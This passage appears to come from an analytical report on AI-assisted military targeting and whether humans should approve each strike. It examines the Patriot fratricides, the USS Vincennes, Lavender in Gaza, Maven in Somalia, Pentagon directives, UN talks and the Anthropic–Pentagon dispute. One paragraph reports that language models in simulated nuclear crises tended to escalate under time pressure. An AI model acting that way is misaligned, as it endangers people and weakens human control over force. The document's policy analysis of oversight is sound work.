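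Patriot operators can choose between two engagement modes. In automatic mode, the system fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person stops it, so the human is on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, but a person in the loop must order the engagement. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. Human review did not prevent the error because the operator had very little information beyond the machine's classification.

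In 2005, a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the incidents to a series of human and machine failures. It judged Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita add that crews had learned through rote drills to react quickly, and that the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged them to trust it.

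That reputation was 12 years old and came from a different war. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very reliable classifier produces many false threats. Suppose a battery tracks 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles, detects all the missiles, and misclassifies one friendly flight in 1,000 as a threat. It will report 20 threats, half of them friendly aircraft. A crew told only that the system is 99.9% accurate on friendly flights may not realise that so many of its reported threats are false.

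Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules instead of fitting them to training data, so the system was not stale in the way a detector trained on old images can be. But the effect on the operators was much the same, because they trusted the system as much as its performance under earlier conditions had justified. The misclassified aircraft belonged to the coalition, and neither crew was trying to make its aircraft look like a missile, so Iraqi adaptation did not cause the errors.

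### The USS Vincennes, 1988

The Navy's Aegis system performs much the same tasks as Patriot and can also fire without human input, but the Navy has traditionally left more of the work to people. Several sailors help identify each aircraft on the radar, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 naval training document warns them that the equipment that queries transponders may malfunction.

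On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter. At the time, the ship was fighting Iranian boats, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

The Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives a more complicated account than the common summary, which makes it look as if the crew simply refused to believe a machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, for example, write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

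The ship's recordings confirm that the airliner climbed steadily and that its transponder sent a civilian code. But Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner on screen. Sailors had to interpret the codes themselves, and one of them also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably picked it up from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport the airliner had just left.

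The altitude was available too, but not on the large displays the captain was watching. Crew members had to read it as a number on a smaller screen and compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was rising or falling. Some called out that it was descending. Investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led these crew members to distort the data without realising it.

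The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft was a possible threat. His crew gave him a consistent but false account, and the evidence against it was a small number that he was not looking at. Algorithm aversion describes this failure only loosely, because the crew had no clear recommendation to reject and misread or misreported correct data. Neither a stale record nor a disguise by Iran played a part.

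The comparison with Patriot is useful mainly because the two services used such similar machines so differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Army tended to rely on the system and the Navy on the human, and that both approaches carried risk. Two accidents can't show which approach is safer, because we would also need to know how many engagements each service handled correctly. Some of the evidence for the Navy's attitude also dates from after the shootdown and may partly reflect lessons from it.

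The 1991 document also instructs sailors to assume that an aircraft is hostile if time is short and it fails to send the correct reply. This complicates the contrast, because a service may encourage its people to question the equipment and still tell them to shoot if they are still in doubt.

### The disputed review of Lavender's targets

Lavender, the Israeli system that gives people in Gaza a risk score, is the hardest of these cases to assess. No official inquiry has published an account of how officers used it, so the evidence comes mainly from journalists' interviews.

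Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. He based his account on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the usual check was to make sure the person Lavender had marked was male, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. They also said that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

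If Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, checking each person's sex removes only the women among those 100. It doesn't catch a man whom the software has confused with someone else. Twenty seconds might be enough for the last step of a longer process in which analysts have already compared several sources, but it would be far too short for the whole review.

The Israeli military denies that its review of targets was as limited as Abraham's sources described. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described its software as a tool that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently against the relevant legal definitions and military directives. The military's account of the review describes what the rules required, while Abraham's sources described what they and their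 colleagues did, so both could be accurate.

Later reporting casts doubt on whether the official account describes actual practice. The Washington Post reported in December 2024, citing people familiar with the system, that when the war began the military relaxed its requirement for human intelligence to corroborate Lavender's predictions. In the experiments, however, Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes based on AI than on human analysis, though they didn't face a commander asking for more targets. Outsiders can't establish how common the 20-second review was without records of how long officers spent on each case and how often they refused.

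It is also unclear what was wrong with the data. Abraham's sources mentioned people who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. That record would be stale, because it was correct until the phone changed hands. There may also have been distribution shift. Frequent changes of residence reportedly counted towards a person's score, and the war forced most of Gaza's population to move, many of them repeatedly. Frequent moves, once unusual, would therefore have become common among civilians. No public evidence shows whether the developers adjusted for this.

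### Conditions for useful review

All four cases involved people who could in principle have prevented the mistake. What they lacked varied.

| Case | Time to decide | What could have corrected the mistake | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Days, for more than 1,000 targets | A recent image, the 2019 remarks or a business listing | Stale record |
| Patriot | About a minute for the Tornado | Information on friendly flights from outside the battery | Wrong classification that people accepted |
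| Vincennes | Less than four minutes | Successive altitude readings | Correct data that people misread |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds, but disputed | Evidence that the software had not used | Disputed, possibly including stale links between phones and owners |

Reviewers need enough time to check the recommendation against other evidence, and how much they need depends on the target. A crew that thinks a missile is a minute away can't wait for a satellite image, so most of the improvement has to come beforehand, through better displays and practice with false alarms. On the Vincennes, an arrow beside the aircraft's symbol showing whether it was climbing might have helped more than another 30 seconds to decide.

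Unlike a moving target, a building will still be there tomorrow. Commanders may want to hit many fixed targets at once, before the enemy can respond, but they rarely need to hit every one in the first wave. At Minab, leaving doubtful sites for the second day would have given reviewers more time, with little military disadvantage. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to consult new evidence, and several reviews after 2019 failed because nobody did.

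That evidence has to be independent of whatever the reviewer is checking. Suppose a target goes through five reviews, each of which misses half of all errors. If the reviews are independent, about 3 errors in 100 get through all five. If all five reviewers rely on the same database entry and fail on the same cases, 50 in 100 get through, and the last four reviews increase confidence without catching any more errors.

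Independent evidence can be public and easy to obtain. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Public maps also contain errors, and an opponent could edit some of them to protect a military site, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than automatically remove a target. For a system like Lavender, independent evidence would be information that did not contribute to the score, because rechecking a phone record that raised a man's score can't confirm who he is.

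Someone who finds a problem must also be able to stop the strike. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 could write a remark, but it had no effect on the target list. Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist had no part in the planning. The people who received the warnings about old intelligence had the authority to act on them, but could apparently dismiss them and carry on.

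One remedy would be for the software to block approval of any fixed target with old intelligence until someone has confirmed what the site is now used for. A commander could still override the block, but would have to do so for each target and record a reason. The rule would be meant largely to slow down expedient approvals. It would be dangerous in air defence, where a blocked launch could leave a ship or battery unprotected.

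Reviewers should be able to see how old the information is, measured from the latest evidence of what a site is used for or, for a phone, from when somebody last confirmed who was carrying it. A label showing the date of the last review would have made the Minab building's entry look more current than it was, because people reviewed the building several times after 2019 without updating the entry.

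Dates also help a hurried staff decide which targets to check first. Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets depend on evidence more than three years old, and a team needs half an hour to check one against a new image. Ten teams could check all 300 in 15 hours. If 900 targets depend on evidence that old, the same work takes 45 hours, and commanders will be more tempted to dismiss the warnings. In that case, the staff could start with sites in or next to towns, where a mistake is likely to kill the most civilians. Dates would not have helped the crews of the Patriot batteries or the Vincennes, whose radar data were only seconds old.

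## Arguments for and against a human in the decision loop

In most of the cases above, a person approved a strike that should never have happened. Both sides can cite these failures, critics as evidence that human approval doesn't work and supporters as reasons to do it properly. The rule in dispute would require a human in the loop for every use of force. Its demands differ between target selection, where an army decides to attack and often has hours or days, and missile defence, where the other side has already attacked and there may be only seconds to respond.

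### What current rules require

The main legal duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. They must not go ahead with an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must call it off if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every state.

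Article 57 doesn't mention separate approval for each strike. "Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so the article requires more precaution before striking a warehouse that will still be there next week than before firing at an object that may hit a ship in a minute.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which does not amount to requiring a human in the loop. Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that US policy chose the phrase deliberately, to cover a wide range of systems while keeping people responsible for all of them. The directive also calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Most new autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials.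 One exemption covers supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vehicles or ships from sudden or saturation attacks, provided they fire at objects, not people.

The directive doesn't cover decision-support systems, so whether it applies to a model depends on how an army uses the model. It requires tests against an adaptive adversary if a drone uses a recognition model to choose its own targets, but not if the same model only fills a target list for an officer to approve. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to close this gap by naming one accountable person for each engagement, having operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and requiring legal reviews of the software.

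The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, covers military AI in general. States that endorse it agree to train users to guard against automation bias, define each system's uses clearly and test each system throughout its life. The testing commitment is the most relevant to stale models, but the declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't set a testing schedule.

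The latest United Nations text is the final report of a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, who met under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to UN transcripts, they adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgment to comply with international law, but that Russia, the United States and other countries weakened it, and that it lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those references would have been the most useful for dealing with a model that goes out of date.

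States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the final report changed to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the new version because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control (UN transcripts). Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon (UN transcripts).

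In November, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the ICRC as regretting that states did not agree to negotiate a binding instrument immediately, as 163 countries had urged in a General Assembly committee the month before. The instrument may not cover software like Maven, which leaves the engagement of targets to people. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

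### Judgement when the data are poor

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, makes perhaps the best-known case for keeping a human in the loop. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier. Decisions also need data and judgement, meaning working out which outcomes matter and how much. Data and judgement become more valuable as prediction gets easier, and war often lacks good data and clear aims.

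Goldfarb and Lindsay think full automation suits tasks with both good data and clear aims, such as some routine administration. If the data are good but the aims are hard to specify, people and machines should work together. If the aims are clear but the data are poor, the danger is premature automation. An adapting opponent can push a detector into this last category even if its software doesn't change. The order to find launchers is still clear, but the training data no longer show what launchers look like. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to attack data and judgement for this reason, so adaptation strengthens their argument.

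People often claim that a human will notice when a situation is new, but this is a weaker argument for having a person approve each alert. An analyst looking at a convincing dummy launcher may see nothing unusual, and a person who only reviews alerts cannot notice a launcher that did not trigger an alert.

Supporters can reply that people learn from much less evidence than a model does. An informant's report that launchers are now in sheds gives a detector nothing to train on, but an officer can pass it to every analyst the same afternoon. Suppose the opponent changes tactics every eight weeks and an update takes six, so the detector finds 56% of launchers on average. If analysts learn about the sheds after one week and search the footage themselves, they might raise the hit rate from 45% to 60% for the five weeks left before the update. The average would then rise to about 66%. It would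 stay at 56% if the analysts only approved or rejected alerts.

People may also be better than software at planning a surprise. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Peter Layton argues that surprise depends on the enemy commander's state of mind, which software can't measure. He expects teams of people and software to drift towards attrition, because software can measure that. He wonders whether Ukraine's Delta system contributed to the static fighting of 2023, but concedes that this can't be proved. Minefields and ammunition shortages are at least as plausible an explanation.

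The argument for a human in the loop is weaker in missile defence, because physics limits how a missile can disguise its flight and operators may have no time to think. It still applies in part, since people can decide beforehand which objects the system may fire at and update that decision when the enemy introduces a new drone.

### Legal duties and the moral crumple zone

The legal argument for a human in the loop rests on who has duties under humanitarian law. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reports that the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. A detector can't do "everything feasible" to verify a target, because it has no obligation and no information about what else people could have checked. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is even harder to delegate. Software may estimate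 how many people are in a building, but the advantage of destroying it depends on what the commander plans to do next.

Türkiye's statement points to the main objection. The law requires people to meet these duties, but not necessarily to approve every shot. A commander might verify in advance that a system is accurate enough for a certain area and time. If software recognises civilians better than a tired lieutenant does, the duty to take feasible precautions may require the commander to use it.

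This objection is persuasive while the system's accuracy is known. Once the opponent adapts, last month's test no longer shows that the system is accurate enough, and somebody has to decide whether to rely on it for a given target. This makes the duty harder to fulfil in advance. An opponent who disguises launchers as farm lorries also makes verification harder for both people and machines, and puts farmers in more danger.

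A related argument is that someone must be accountable. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from an international coalition of campaign groups, argues that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. If an officer must sign for a strike, the officer has a reason to ask questions and victims have someone to hold to account.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives the most serious reason to doubt this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails, and this protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a valve the command to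 close, even though the valve was stuck open. Investigators still put much of the blame on the operators.

If a stale model gives a lorry a 67% chance of being a launcher when the true figure is now 20%, an officer may review the evidence in good faith and still approve the strike. Palantir's position is that humans remain responsible for selecting targets and the government for the quality of the data. This is a normal division of duties in a contract, but after a mistake it makes the person who approved the strike easier to identify than whoever delayed the update.

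Approval can then become a formality. The Brennan Center, an American legal think tank quoted in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, warns that commanders may defer too readily to recommendations they are supposed to verify. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point. Kahn goes further and argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. In the experiments described earlier, however, reviewers sometimes trusted software too little, so approval isn't always automatic.

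Elish's argument is better read as a case for dividing responsibility correctly than for removing the reviewer. An army could hold the reviewing officer responsible for what they were able to check, the commander for the pace they set, and whoever kept an old model in service for that decision. Kahn notes that armed forces already have rules for assigning responsibility when ships run aground or planes crash. Investigators of those accidents examine maintenance and training as well as the actions of whoever was at the controls.

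This applies mainly to target selection, where there are records to examine and usually enough time to make a real choice. In missile defence, an operator who has 30 seconds to decide and full responsibility for the result is almost a textbook example of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failures of a system they had little control over.

### A pause before escalation

Human approval also slows things down, which can be useful in a crisis because it gives someone a chance to question a warning before weapons are fired. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the satellite sensors.

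Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that language models in simulated nuclear crises tended strongly to escalate under time pressure. Simulations are weak evidence of what a fielded system would do, particularly if its users never intend it to make such decisions. The results are still a reason not to assume that software would be less likely than people to escalate.

People in the loop aren't always calm. The crew of the Vincennes had nearly four minutes, during which they became more convinced that an airliner was attacking. Petrov had trained as an engineer and distrusted a system he knew to be new, and another officer might have reported an attack. Supporters of a human in the loop can still fairly claim that a pause gives people a chance to bring in information from elsewhere. A pause is most valuable when waiting does little harm and the action can't be undone, as with a first strike on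 another country's launch site.

An opponent can exploit a system whether or not a person must approve its response. If the system responds automatically, someone who wants a war, including a third party, could provoke it with a decoy. If a person must approve the response, an attacker has an incentive to strike before anyone can give approval. When the response would be an attack across a border, provocation seems the greater danger, because it may be easy to repeat. Provocation is less of a concern when the response is to shoot down unmanned missiles, because destroying a decoy wastes an interceptor but rarely starts a war.

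### Speed, saturation and lost links

Saturation attacks provide the strongest argument for automatic fire. Suppose 60 drones approach a base at 50 metres a second and the radar detects them 10 kilometres away. The defenders have 200 seconds to respond. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each engagement, one operator can approve 20 in that time, leaving the other 40 drones untouched. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 exists for attacks of this kind.

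More operators would help, and three could just about cover the 60 drones. But if the attacker adds 60 inexpensive decoys, the base needs six operators. An adapting opponent therefore strengthens the argument for automation, because adding a decoy usually takes less effort than training an operator.

Automation doesn't solve the whole problem. If 60 armed drones and 60 decoys attack a base with 60 interceptors that never miss, and its system can't tell the two apart, it will destroy about 30 of each and let about 30 armed drones through. A stale model may do worse than chance if the opponent has designed the decoys to look more dangerous than the armed drones. The base needs a better way to distinguish them, and people may have to work that out between attacks.

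Advocates of faster targeting sometimes make the same argument for offensive strikes. It is much less convincing there, because an attacker who plans 1,000 strikes for the first day has created most of the time pressure. The need to hit air defences before they are ready might justify less review for a transmitting radar, but not for a warehouse that somebody added to a target list years ago.

If a drone's operator must approve a strike at the moment it happens, the drone cannot strike once the opponent jams its radio link. This is perhaps the clearest case of an adversary adapting directly against human control, since the opponent may jam the link because a person is at the other end of it.

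A drone that loses its link doesn't have to choose its own target. An operator can confirm a tank while the link still works and let software steer the drone for the last few hundred metres. The first version of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, barred semi-autonomous systems on unmanned platforms that had lost communications from engaging any target an authorised operator hadn't already selected. Controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable also avoids jamming. But if a drone has to fly a long way through jamming before it sees anything, an army has to choose between leaving some targets alone and letting the software select them.

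If jamming cuts a drone's link and the army lets the software select targets, the drone sends back no footage, so the army may not learn what the drone attacked or missed. Jamming therefore removes the operator and much of the evidence that the model has gone stale. That is a good reason to limit such drones to small areas where the army knows there are no civilians. The jamming argument for letting software select targets hardly applies to missile defence, because the crew of a ship or an air-defence battery is on board or nearby.

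### Human error as a reason for automation

People tire, panic and hold on to old beliefs. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for the strike on the school at Minab. Kahn gives the example of a US Navy F/A-18 taking off from an aircraft carrier by catapult. Under the flight manual, the pilot must stay "out of the loop" and monitor the launch closely. The computer sets the right angle for the climb, and a pilot who tries to help makes a crash more likely.

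The comparison shows that human control isn't always safer, but a catapult launch is close to ideal for automation. The physics stays the same, the designers can test the procedure thousands of times, and no opponent can change the length of the deck to make the computer fail. If an opponent could do that, a pilot ready to take control would seem more useful.

When an adversary adapts, human beliefs can become outdated too. An analyst who spent a year finding launchers in fields may keep looking there long after the launchers have moved. This possibility weakens any claim that people naturally stay up to date, but it doesn't show that software would do better, because the software may have been trained on data from the same year.

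Because people make mistakes, armies have good reason to use software to check their decisions as well as to propose targets. Suppose analysts propose 1,000 targets, 50 of them civilian, and the final reviewers miss 40% of those errors, leaving 20 mistaken strikes. If a program then compares each target with recent images and also misses 40% of the errors, independently of the reviewers, only eight mistaken strikes remain. Removing the reviewers and keeping the program would bring the number back to 20. The extra check will also reject some real targets, which is a small loss when the target is a building, in most cases, but can be fatal when it is an approaching missile.

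### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

Some supporters of military AI claim it protects civilians. A US defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* called Maven a "better layer of protection" for them. The article reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had meanwhile shrunk from 40 staff to nine. If the claim is right, the case for human review is weaker. Evidence from the software's first use would help test the claim.

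Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven was introduced in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
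|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose more than threefold, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate for the other 19. The rise in the rate is itself uncertain. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with at least 31 of the 153 later ones, and a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

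Other changes around the same time could have increased the number of strikes or the harm from each one. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept (2020)). The new policy also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes (Oladipo (2026), *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*). Private contractors took on a larger role too.

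The effects of Maven and the looser rules are hard to separate because the rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Comparing only the nine months under the new rules with the two years after Maven would remove part of the problem, though it would leave very few strikes to compare. The best comparison would be between strikes that used AI and those that didn't, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which did.

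The study therefore can't show that Maven killed civilians, and Shabibi's article for The Intercept acknowledges the other causes. But the study does make it harder to argue that Maven reduced harm to civilians. If the software had greatly reduced harm, one might expect some sign of it, although looser rules could have hidden a modest benefit. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply contains no figures. The study also covers early software from 2017 to 2019, and a current version could be much better or face a much more adaptable enemy.

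Shabibi also describes a case in Syria that shows how a correct detection can contribute to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two of the friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but the decision to attack depended on who was inside, which the human in the loop apparently didn't know.

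### More lawful strikes

Better accuracy might not reduce total harm. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that decision-support systems weaken restraint even if every strike is lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, often because they lacked the staff to find them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

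If the software halved the civilian harm from each strike but the army carried out ten times as many, total harm would be five times as high. Having a person approve each strike wouldn't prevent this, because each one could pass the legal test on its own. Layton describes a similar effect in Gaza, where foot soldiers came to dominate the target lists because they were easier to locate than senior commanders. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war.

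Shereshevsky calls his argument theoretical and leaves open whether a state in a bitter war would attack almost as widely without the software, using less precise intelligence. More strikes could also end a war sooner. In Somalia, the number of strikes grew faster than the deaths per strike, which fits his argument, but a change in policy would have produced the same pattern.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest presuming a strike unlawful if software helped select the target and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that a defender might respond by moving its soldiers and equipment closer to civilians. A published threshold, like a published classifier, is especially vulnerable to this adaptation. A secret threshold would be harder to exploit but also harder for outsiders to enforce.

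### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of reliability became a public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. In a post on 26 February, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, presented this request as common sense. He wrote that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, or in mass surveillance, which he said was illegal. He argued that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardise military operations and put troops at risk, and that no company should dictate how the department makes operational decisions. He gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. the next day to decide.

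Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the terms in a statement later that day. He insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He described partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine as vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence. But he argued that current AI models weren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that nobody could expect such weapons to exercise the judgement of professional troops. He said that Anthropic had offered to help with research to make these weapons more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. The next day, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

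The two statements are closer on human involvement than the dispute suggests. They differ mainly over who should set the limit and how permanent it should be. Anthropic wanted it in the contract, partly because it knew its model's weaknesses. The Pentagon wanted to rely on law and its own policy, which elected officials can change and a supplier can't veto. Both positions have weaknesses, because a company can't see most of what happens in an operation, and a government that sets its own limits can relax them when they become inconvenient.

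Neither statement settles what to do about decision support. Anthropic's exception covered weapons that select and engage targets without people, so it did not rule out using Claude to help rank targets for an officer to approve. Those rankings also need to be reliable, and an opponent's new tactics can make them less so whether the limit is in a contract or a directive.

### Positions between full control and none

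Many of the arguments favour different rules for different uses. For missile defence, the obvious compromise is a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can stop it. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 already allows this. The Patriot accidents suggest that the supervisor's ability to stop the system matters less than the conditions under which it may fire automatically. A commander could permit automatic fire for 20 minutes, in one sector and only at objects that behave like missiles, then go back to approving each shot when friendly aircraft are due. Somebody would also have to check those conditions against the enemy's latest decoys. A person should still decide whether to fire at anything that may have a crew, if there is time.

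Strikes on people and fixed sites should require stricter approval. Both the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Their proposal doesn't cover an officer who approves a name on a software-generated list, but a similar concern applies, because a person's appearance or phone records may not show whether they are a fighter. Before approving a strike on a building, an army could require a current image and independent evidence of how the building is used, although this would slow some useful strikes. An opponent could exploit the delay by moving equipment often, so strikes on mobile launchers may need a faster procedure than strikes on the buildings where they are hidden.

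In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that people direct autonomous systems through something like mission command instead of approving each action. They regard "meaningful human control" as too close to micromanagement for forces with many robots. Under mission command, which many Western armies already use, a commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry out the order.

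A subordinate who understands an order's purpose can see when the order no longer makes sense. A sergeant ordered to destroy launchers in farm sheds will probably stop if families have moved in, but a detector will continue unless someone has given it a way to recognise the change. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate machines "Yes and No" on several principles of mission command, depending on the context. An adapting opponent makes this problem worse because it looks for situations that the commander didn't anticipate when setting limits.

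Command-level limits are therefore more convincing if they expire. For example, a commander could authorise a detector for one valley and one week, with limits on expected civilian harm for each strike and in total. The authorisation would lapse early if random checks showed that the hit rate or the share of correct alerts had fallen below a set level. To renew it, the commander would have to review recent results and sign again. This requires far fewer decisions than approving every strike, and each would concern something the commander can judge. It would still be a poor substitute for individual approval of a strike on a school-sized building in a town, where a single error may kill more than a hundred people before the next check is due.
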